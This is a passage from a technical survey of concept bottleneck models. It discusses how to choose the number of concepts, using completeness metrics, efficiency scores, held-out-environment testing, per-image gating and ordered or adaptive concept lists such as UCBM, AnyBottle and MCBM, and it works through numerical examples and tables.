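A subset qualifies only if both ratios reach the target on validation data. The search ranks the concepts by importance, takes the shortest qualifying list from the top of the ranking, and then tries to delete each concept in turn, starting with the least important. The main experiments used a target of 100%, and a further test used lower targets. One of the three datasets contains photographs of white blood cells, and another contains simulated login events.

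| Dataset | All concepts | 90% target | 95% target | 98% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 24 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| CUB | 112 | 64 | 88 | 94 | 99 |
| Simulated logins | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The choice of target changes the subset size by only two concepts on blood cells, but raising the target from 90% to 100% on CUB adds 35. The subsets are large partly because the model must also be able to recover the omitted concepts from them, including any that don't affect the label. A designer who only needs to predict the label could probably use fewer concepts.

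The sets for individual blood-cell types are much smaller:

| Cell type | Concepts in its set | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrophil | 3 | Band-shaped nucleus, small granules, clear cytoplasm |
| Eosinophil | 5 | Red granules, nucleus with several lobes |
| Basophil | 6 | Purple granules, dense chromatin |
| Monocyte | 8 | Indented nucleus, vacuoles in the cytoplasm |
| Lymphocyte | 11 | Large nucleus relative to the cytoplasm, light blue cytoplasm |

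The five lists average 6.6 concepts each, but together they contain 19 different concepts. Telling all five types apart would therefore take about as many concepts as the shared set of 18.

A set can also be sufficient for the model without making sense to a person. On CUB, the set for the California gull contains only "white forehead", which fits many other birds. The set for the cardinal has ten concepts, none of which involves red. It includes "blue forehead" and "yellow underparts", which a cardinal doesn't have and which presumably help rule out other species.

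The search chose each class's concept set using only images of that class, so a set could qualify by making the model predict that class too often. A separate test on images of all the classes would expose this, and the CUB sets did well, with an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on the class itself and the accuracy on everything else) of 97.38%. But the researchers supplied the true values of the selected concepts in that test, and accuracy would probably be lower with predicted concept scores. Also, 34 of the 200 species had no qualifying set.

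A retention target also depends on the quality of the full model. In the earlier example with 60 training examples, a head on 200 concepts overfits and has an error of 0.843. Seven concepts already give a lower error of 0.81, so a practitioner with a 100% target would stop there, even though 32 concepts would reduce the error to 0.46. The comparison should be with the best model on the curve, which may not be the largest.

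### Completeness and explained variance

Completeness is the share of a trained network's performance that a set of concepts can account for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (the network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If a ten-class network is 90% accurate and the best accuracy achievable from its concepts is 82%, completeness is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.9, where 10% is the accuracy of random guessing. To estimate the best accuracy from the concepts, a small trained network converts the concept scores back into the original network's internal representation, and the original network's remaining layers make the prediction. The conversion can be nonlinear, so a CBM with a linear head may be less accurate than this estimate.

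Stopping when completeness stops rising can fail badly. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, and the label depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. If even one concept is missing from the model, it can predict the label no better than chance. Completeness therefore stays at 0 until the last concept raises it to 1, and a practitioner looking for steady gains would stop near the start. Real tasks are seldom this extreme, but milder cases occur whenever two concepts matter mainly in combination.

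A high score doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful either, because enough random directions can reproduce the whole embedding. Yeh and colleagues note that if the score is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on features that are hard to explain.

It is sometimes easier to measure how well the concepts reconstruct the embedding, because that needs no labels. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect the two measures:

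completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

All three are root-mean-square errors. Reconstruction error is the difference between the original embedding and the one rebuilt from the concepts. Fidelity error is the resulting change in the network's output. Completeness error is the smallest output error that any head on the concepts could achieve. L is the largest factor by which the network's last part can magnify a change in the embedding. If the reconstruction error is 0.2 and L is 3, the concepts can reproduce the output with an error of at most 0.6.

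But the bound can be very loose. Suppose an embedding has two independent entries of variance 1 and the network uses only the first. A concept that measures the first entry has a completeness error of 0 but a reconstruction error of 1. A practitioner who used reconstruction error to decide when to stop would add a concept for the second entry, which the network ignores.

Explained variance, which Stammer and colleagues track as their list grows, avoids this problem because it measures how well the concepts reproduce the network's output. But a fixed threshold does not account for how many labelled examples are available to train the head. In the example where every ten concepts halve the unexplained variance, reaching 90% takes 34 concepts, 95% takes 44 and 99% takes 67. Error was lowest with 32 concepts for 60 labelled examples and 84 for 600. A 95% threshold would therefore give too long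 a list for 60 examples and too short a list for 600.

### Comparing with a model that has a bypass

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the accuracy of a second model as the standard of completeness. Their method, CT-CBM, builds bottlenecks for classifying texts such as news stories and film synopses:

1. A language model names the topics in each text, and the method groups similar topics into concepts. "Demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", for example, both become "supernatural entities".
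2. The initial set has enough concepts for at least 99% of the training texts to contain one or more of them.
3. The method trains the model with and without a residual that bypasses the concepts.
4. If the version without the residual reaches at least 95% of the other's performance, the method stops and discards the residual. Otherwise it adds more concepts and trains again.

Bhan and colleagues report that CT-CBM matches the accuracy of competing methods with fewer concepts. The 95% threshold still allows a sizable increase in errors. If the version with the residual is 90% accurate, the method can stop at 85.5%, which raises the error rate from 10% to 14.5%. The rule also depends on how well the residual has learned. With little data or a strong penalty on its weights, the residual may add almost nothing, and an incomplete set of concepts would then meet the threshold.

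A bypass can also show roughly how many concepts are missing. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added unnamed directions to a label-free CBM on CIFAR-10, and accuracy levelled off after about 15 of them. Its method, Res-CBM, then replaces such directions one by one with named concepts from a pool. A designer can use the same test to see whether a longer list could help before looking for concepts to add.

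### One score for accuracy and size

Some researchers combine accuracy and size in a single score, so that the best model is simply the one with the highest score. Shang and colleagues define concept utilisation efficiency as

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average letters per concept)

A longer list raises this score only if accuracy grows in proportion, which soon becomes impossible. In their CIFAR-10 results, a model with 175 concepts averaging nine letters is 80.4% accurate and scores 5.11. Their own model, with 247 concepts averaging seven letters, is 88.0% accurate and scores 5.09. The first model scores higher despite making about 60% more errors. Halving the length of every phrase would double the score at the same accuracy, as would halving the number of concepts.

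Zhao and colleagues propose a gentler penalty, called concept-efficient accuracy:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

Here m is the number of concepts and β sets the strength of the penalty. The base k is log₂ of the number of classes, rounded up, which is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that could distinguish all the classes. For 200 species it is 8, because 2⁸ = 256. The experiments use β = 0.25.

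Applying the formula to Yan and colleagues' accuracy curve for CUB shows how β determines the answer:

| β | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | 312 concepts | Size chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7 | 48.6 | 60.3 | 65.2 | 312 |
| 0.25 | 31.7 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 | 16 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 | 8.5 | 8 |

Among these four sizes, the choice is 32 for any β between about 0.15 and 0.97. With CUE it would be 8, assuming the phrases are equally long at every size. The formulas make a judgement about the value of accuracy look like a measurement, so a designer who uses one should report the chosen size for several values of β.

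β can also change the ranking of methods. With β at 0.25, PS-CBM has the highest average score, 59.0, and Res-CBM scores 56.7. A rough calculation from the published averages puts Res-CBM ahead once β exceeds about 0.5, because it uses 291 concepts instead of 545, although it is 6.5 points less accurate.

The theoretical minimum number of concepts is also a poor guide to how many a model needs. Eight yes-or-no concepts can distinguish 200 species only if every species has its own combination of answers. Most of the 256 combinations would then be in use, so a single wrong answer would usually produce another species' combination. Shang and colleagues suggest a number between this minimum and the number of entries in the embedding. For CUB with a 512-entry embedding, that means anything from 8 to 511.

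CEA also fails in small cases. With two classes, as in a yes-or-no diagnosis, k is 1 and the score is undefined because there is no logarithm to base 1. With more classes and a single concept, log_k m is zero and the score is infinite. Because m counts the whole vocabulary, a sparse head's short explanations also don't improve the score.

### Holding out a whole environment

All these rules can choose too many concepts if the designer applies them only to data from the training environment. Suppose a ranked list has three concepts that describe an animal, followed by three that describe its background. In training, each concept's score averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with noise of variance 1 that is independent across concepts. In a new environment, the background scores are pure noise.

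| Number of concepts | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 89.0% |

A designer who wants the highest accuracy on data like the training data would choose six concepts. One who accepts a loss of one point, or aims to retain 99% of that accuracy, would choose five. If the designer measures accuracy in an environment not used in training, the best number is three.

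Testing on a held-out environment can also lead practitioners to keep more concepts. In the earlier toy model, the background concept ranked first by training accuracy. Choosing the shortest list within two points of the best accuracy on familiar data would keep only that concept, whereas choosing by accuracy after the shift would keep all three.

To apply this test with four hospitals, a designer uses data from three to choose the concepts and train a model for each concept-set size, tests the models on the fourth, and repeats this until each hospital has been held out. The designer has to select the concepts afresh each time, because otherwise images from the held-out hospital will have influenced the list. Four hospitals give only four results per size, too few for a reliable standard error, so it is better to look at the worst result as well as the average.

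### A procedure

The following steps combine these rules. The example is a hypothetical classifier of skin lesions, with photographs from five clinics.

1. **Choose which count to limit.** If an expert must approve every concept, limit K. If users read explanations, limit concepts per decision, or NEC as an approximation. Set the limit before looking at any accuracy figures.
2. **Set one clinic aside for the final test.** Use the other four for development. If the data come from a single place, look for other differences to hold out, such as camera type or year.
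3. **Clean the pool.** Remove duplicates and concepts that the scorer can't detect, and ask an expert to remove concepts that describe the setting.
4. **Trace the curve.** Try sizes that double each time, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80. For each one, hold out the four clinics in turn, and tune the penalty on the head's weights using only the other three.
5. **Run a random baseline at every size.** Replace the concepts with random phrases, and keep the backbone, K, NEC and training method the same. Average over several random draws. If the scorer learns from labels, retrain it with the random phrases too, because an untrained random layer would miss the labelling shortcut found in VLG-CBM.
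6. **Take the smallest size within the tolerance.** Use accuracy on the held-out clinics, not on familiar photographs. If that size exceeds the limit from step 1, use the limit and report the accuracy lost.
7. **Shorten the explanations.** Keep K fixed and strengthen the penalty until accuracy on the held-out clinics falls below the tolerance, then go back one step. Repeat the random baseline at the final K and NEC.
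8. **Test once on the fifth clinic.** Report K, NEC and concepts per decision along with the accuracy.

Suppose steps 4 and 5 give these results:

| Vocabulary size (K) | Familiar photographs | Held-out clinics | Random phrases, held-out clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 72% | 55% |
| 20 | 85% | 78% | 63% |
| 40 | 88% | 79% | 71% |
| 80 | 90% | 75% | 74% |

With a tolerance of two points, a practitioner would choose 20 concepts. These beat random phrases by 15 points, so their meaning contributes a good deal. A practitioner who tested only on familiar photographs would have chosen 80 concepts, which beat random phrases by only one point on the held-out clinics.

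If random phrases perform almost as well as the chosen concepts even at the chosen size, a longer list will seldom help, because adding length usually improves random phrases more than good concepts. The designer should try a shorter list or a lower NEC, and check whether the scorer detects the named concepts.

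## Does every input need the same number of concepts?

The rules in the previous section fix one list of concepts for a whole dataset, but some images need far fewer of them than others. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted how many concepts account for nearly all of a prediction on ImageNet. Goldfish, umbrellas and jigsaw puzzles typically needed only one, while golden retrievers and titi monkeys needed about 13. A model can therefore keep a large set of concepts and use only a few for each image, if it has a way to choose them.

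### A gate for each image

Their model, UCBM, takes its concept directions from a trained network's own embeddings and scores an image by the cosine between its embedding and each direction. These cosines are almost never exactly zero, so even an absent concept adds something to the class totals. UCBM prevents this with a gate between the scores and the head:

1. Subtract an offset from each score. Training sets a separate offset for each concept.
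2. Keep the k largest results and set the rest to zero.
3. Pass the results to a sparse linear head.

Suppose a photograph of a cardinal scores 0.60 for "red plumage", 0.45 for "thick beak", 0.30 for "raised crest" and 0.20 for "webbed feet", and every offset is 0.10. With k = 2, the head receives 0.50 for the plumage, 0.35 for the beak and zero for the other two.

The table compares UCBM with and without the gate. A concept is active if it has a nonzero score and a nonzero weight for at least one class. The "95% count" is NCC at 95% coverage, computed only for the predicted class.

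| Dataset | Vocabulary size (K) | Active concepts with gate | 95% count, no gate | 95% count, gate | Accuracy, no gate | Accuracy, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 42 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 79.80% | 79.32% |
| CUB | 200 | 64 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 75.15% | 74.96% |
| Places365 | 1,825 | 162 | 46.1 | 24.7 | 52.41% | 51.20% |

On ImageNet, the gate leaves 1.4% of the vocabulary active and costs half a point of accuracy. (In their 2024 preprint, Schrodi and colleagues reported 21 active concepts, or 0.7%, with an accuracy of 79.03%, compared with 79.60% without the gate.)

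The number of active concepts fell by a factor of 71, but the 95% count fell by less than half. The sparse head already used only a few concepts to compute the total for any one class. The rest were active only because they affected other classes. For the same reason, VLG-CBM had 3,019 active concepts on the average ImageNet image despite an NEC of 5. For a reader who only wants to know why the model chose its answer, the gate helps much less than the active counts suggest.

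This gate also gives every image about the same number of concepts and varies only which ones it selects. Schrodi and colleagues tested two gates that keep every score above its offset, so the number of concepts can vary between images. These gates averaged 43 and 48 active concepts on ImageNet, with accuracy within 0.3 points of the fixed-number gate.

Using few concepts per image did not make UCBM more robust. On images with twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, rotation and low contrast, it was about as accurate as the original network, whose embedding it shares.

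### Building an ordered list

UCBM still has 3,000 concepts in its ImageNet vocabulary. AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, shortens the vocabulary first and then varies how much of it each image uses. Its candidates are the 8,192 features of a sparse autoencoder, which scores each small patch of an image separately. A second network, called the teacher, learns the task from the same embeddings without any bottleneck. AnyBottle then builds its list in rounds:

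1. Fit the current concept scores to the teacher's outputs by least squares, and find the images with the largest remaining error.
2. On those images, find the patches that influence the teacher but not the current head. These are the blind spots.
3. Shortlist the features that are strongly active in the blind spots of several images.
4. Add the shortlisted feature whose scores best match the remaining error, as in matching pursuit, and retrain the head.

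On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, round 11 added a toothed chain as a concept, which helped the model recognise chainsaws, and round 15 added small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The rounds end when the head's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when progress stalls, when no useful candidate remains or when they reach a set limit.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts selected (K) | Accuracy relative to teacher |
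|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

On every dataset except skin lesions, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier trained on the active features of the same dictionary. The order of the concepts also matters. On the dog breeds, the mixed set of animals and machines, and Imagenette, the first 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the full list's accuracy, while skin lesions needed the first 135. Each of these figures is a single cut-off for a whole dataset, not an average over images.

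Classifying seven types of skin lesion took more than twice as many concepts as classifying 102 kinds of flower. Stammer and colleagues cite the difficulty of the task and a weak teacher as reasons. The pool of candidate concepts also affected accuracy. With a dictionary trained only on general images, accuracy was 12.4 points below the teacher's, and adapting the dictionary to the lesions reduced the gap to 2.2 points. With a better-suited pool, a much shorter list might be enough, since De Santis and colleagues came within four points of their own network on seven lesion types using 73 concepts.

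AnyBottle needs fewer concepts partly because it uses graded scores. When each concept could only be present or absent, it needed 90 concepts instead of 34 on Imagenette and 335 instead of 166 on the flower dataset. Graded scores can leak more information, so the shorter list may not be as much easier to understand as its length suggests.

### Stopping when the model is confident

An ordinary head works badly if someone removes half of its inputs, because it has learned to combine all of them. AnyBottle avoids this with nested dropout, a training technique from 2014. At each training step, it picks a length at random between 1 and K and sets every concept after that position to zero. The concept in position j is therefore available with probability

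(K − j + 1) / K

With 34 concepts, the first is always available, the 18th half the time and the last only 3% of the time. The head has to classify as well as it can from the early concepts and use the later ones to refine its predictions.

For a new image, the model can then take the concepts in order and stop as soon as its probability for one class passes a threshold. In Stammer and colleagues' examples, the probability passed 90% after two concepts for a gorilla and after three for a boxer dog. For a polar bear, it took five concepts to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. These photographs were selected, so they show that the number varies but not how many concepts stopping early saves on a typical image.

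The shorter list mainly helps the reader. The autoencoder computes all of its features together, so stopping early saves little computation.

### When the user sets the length

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (MCBM) also trains one model to work with the first few concepts on a fixed list, but the user chooses how many. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The method orders human-labelled concepts before training, each time picking the concept c with the highest value of

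I(c; y) − average of I(c; c′) over the concepts c′ already chosen

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and y is the label. "Red chest" scores poorly once "red breast" is on the list, because the two mean nearly the same thing. The model then learns a separate linear head for each of several list lengths, and all the heads share one concept layer.

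| Concepts used | CUB, 112 available | LAD, 256 available | CelebA, 40 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.94% | 7.76% | 79.40% |
| 16 | 63.24% | 14.64% | 79.50% |
| 32 | 71.80% | 35.40% | 79.52% |
| 64 | 73.21% | 67.34% | |
| All | 73.20% | 97.89% | 79.58% |

LAD is a collection of objects and animals with labelled attributes, and CelebA contains photographs of faces, which the model had to classify as attractive or not. On CelebA, the model is nearly as accurate with eight concepts as with forty, but even 64 are far too few on LAD. Using the same number of concepts for every task would therefore give people unnecessary concepts to read on CelebA and greatly reduce accuracy on LAD.

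The paper also claims that ordering the concepts reduces the expected number a person must correct from order K to order log K. Its own theorem makes this depend on two rates. The list grows by a factor r from each level to the next, and the chance of having to go as far as a given level shrinks by a factor γ. The cost grows as log K only if γ is exactly 1/r. If γ is smaller, the cost stays bounded, and if it is larger, the cost grows as K^α, with

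α = 1 + log γ / log r

On CUB, the paper reports a fitted γ of 0.9636, which does not imply logarithmic growth in K under either of two readings. If each level doubles the list, α is 0.95 and the average number of concepts used grows almost in proportion to K. If the fitted rate instead applies to each single concept, the average levels off near 1/(1 − 0.9636), or about 27 concepts.

### Choosing the next concept from the answers so far

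AnyBottle and MCBM go through their concept lists in the same order for every image. By contrast, a person identifying a bird who saw webbed feet would next look for features that distinguish water birds from one another.

Information pursuit works in this way. It treats concepts as questions and always asks the one whose answer should reveal the most about the label, given the answers so far:

next question = the q that maximises I(q(x); y | answers so far)

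Computing this directly requires a model of how all the answers and labels occur together, which limited the method to simple tasks. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) instead trains a network to pick the next question, and the best possible network picks the same questions as the direct computation. A follow-up, *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023), uses GPT-3 to write the questions and CLIP to answer them.

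Suppose there are four equally common bird species, two water birds and two land birds. "Webbed feet" separates the pairs, "long neck" separates the water birds, and "red plumage" separates the land birds. If each question depends on the previous answer, identifying a bird always takes two questions. A fixed order takes two for one pair and three for the other, an average of 2.5. With 256 species arranged in the same way, the vocabulary has 255 questions, but each bird needs only eight. This assumes every answer is right, since a wrong answer leads to questions about the wrong birds.

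Wang and Paschke build the branches into the model. Their Concept Flow Model groups classes with similar CLIP embeddings into a tree and gives each branching point its own concepts. On CIFAR-10, the first branching point separates animals from vehicles with concepts such as "fur texture", and later ones separate domesticated animals from wild ones and cats from dogs. The probability of a class is essentially the product of the probabilities along its path. The path to "cat" therefore never uses the concept "side doors", which a flat model with one shared list of concepts did use for a cat.

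With 60 concepts on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 91.59% accuracy with an NEC of about 7, while LaBo reached 90.93% with an NEC of about 58. On CUB the tree's NEC was still 109, which is far too many concepts for a person to check.

Replacing the concepts with random phrases lowered the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 76.46%, but a flat CBM with 60 random phrases still reached 89.20%. The tree thus seems to make the meaning of the concepts matter more. Wang and Paschke also varied the number of random phrases:

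| Random phrases in total | Flat CBM | Tree with four branching points |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.01% | 60.76% |
| 64 | 89.78% | 75.95% |
| 128 | 91.26% | 86.30% |
| 256 | 92.25% | 88.94% |
| 512 | 92.63% | 90.39% |

The tree resists random phrases mainly because each branching point has only a few, so most of this resistance disappears as the number of phrases grows. With 256 random phrases in total, each branching point has about 64, and the tree's accuracy of 88.94% is close to the flat model's 89.78% with 64 phrases.

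A tree can also show where a decision went wrong. In one example, the model misclassified a parking meter as a reel. Its confidence was close to 100% at two of the three steps, but at the middle step it gave 69% to "everyday objects" and only 31% to the correct branch, "structures and vehicles". The concepts on the path don't always fit the picture, even when the answer is right. For a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, they included "child-sized cleaning tool", presumably because of the word "clean".

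### Shortcuts and false confidence

AnyBottle chooses concepts that explain the teacher's behaviour, whether or not it is sensible. If the teacher uses the beach to recognise leatherback turtles and the current head doesn't, the method treats the beach as a blind spot and searches for a beach concept to cover it. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck reproduces a teacher's shortcuts, but argue that people can spot them more easily in a short list of concepts.

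Stopping early can then make a shortcut more harmful. In the earlier toy model, the background concept B predicts the label better in training than the animal concept A, so the model uses B first. The log odds from B alone are 4B, and 90% confidence means odds of nine to one, or log odds of about 2.2. The model therefore stops after one concept whenever B is above 0.55 or below −0.55, even after the shift, when B is pure noise.

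| | Training conditions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Images that stop after B | 93% | 58% |
| Accuracy on those images | 99.4% | 50% |
| Accuracy on all images, with stopping | 98.6% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on all images, always using both | 98.7% | 67.3% |

Under training conditions, stopping early cuts the number of concepts used by nearly half and lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point. After the shift, it lowers accuracy by almost five points. The model is also at least 90% confident on more than half the shifted images, though its predictions for those images are no better than guessing.

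The average number of concepts used rises from 1.07 to 1.42 after this shift, which could serve as a warning. But if the backgrounds swap classes, as in Waterbirds, B is as strong as before but predicts the wrong class. The model still stops early on 93% of the images and gets nearly all of them wrong, so the number of concepts used gives no warning. A designer can check for this failure by comparing accuracy with and without early stopping on an environment held out from training.

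### Checking the whole vocabulary

Even when each image's explanation is short, someone still has to name and review the whole list of concepts. UCBM represents its concepts by example image crops, so its 3,000 ImageNet concepts start without names. Schrodi and colleagues looked at 100 of them and found that 12 had more than one meaning, which suggests about 360 in the full vocabulary. They also asked GPT-4o to name concepts, and it made mistakes such as "ocean textures" for crops that looked more like a starry sky.

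Explanations that list the top five concepts for each of 100 images cover at most 500 of the 3,000 concepts. A reviewer who reads only these explanations could easily miss a spurious concept that affects only a few images.

AnyBottle names concepts only after selecting them. Because only a few dozen remain, it can use an automated agent to test each name by generating or editing images, which would be impractical for thousands of concepts. The agent still makes mistakes. It named one Imagenette concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activated the concept probably showed chainsaw handles.

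The problem is larger for language models with built-in concept layers. The model of Madsen and colleagues has more than 33,000 labelled concepts. Each word it writes may depend on only a few of them, but reviewing them all at five seconds each would take about 46 hours.

For a narrow task, a designer can instead add a small bottleneck to an existing language model. Stammer and colleagues did this to Google's open model Gemma with their method, AnyBottle. It selected 94 concepts for sorting news stories into four topics and was 90.4% accurate, the same as a classifier that used 31,477 features. It used 100 concepts to identify the role of sentences in medical abstracts and was 76.0% accurate, compared with 73.6% for a classifier that used 25,893 features.

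Both results depended on a trained teacher. When the teacher was a smaller Gemma model that was only prompted, AnyBottle selected 23 concepts for the medical sentences and was 43.8% accurate. That was 16 points better than the teacher, but a classifier on all the active features of the same model reached 70.9%, so the 23 concepts left out much of the information needed for the task.
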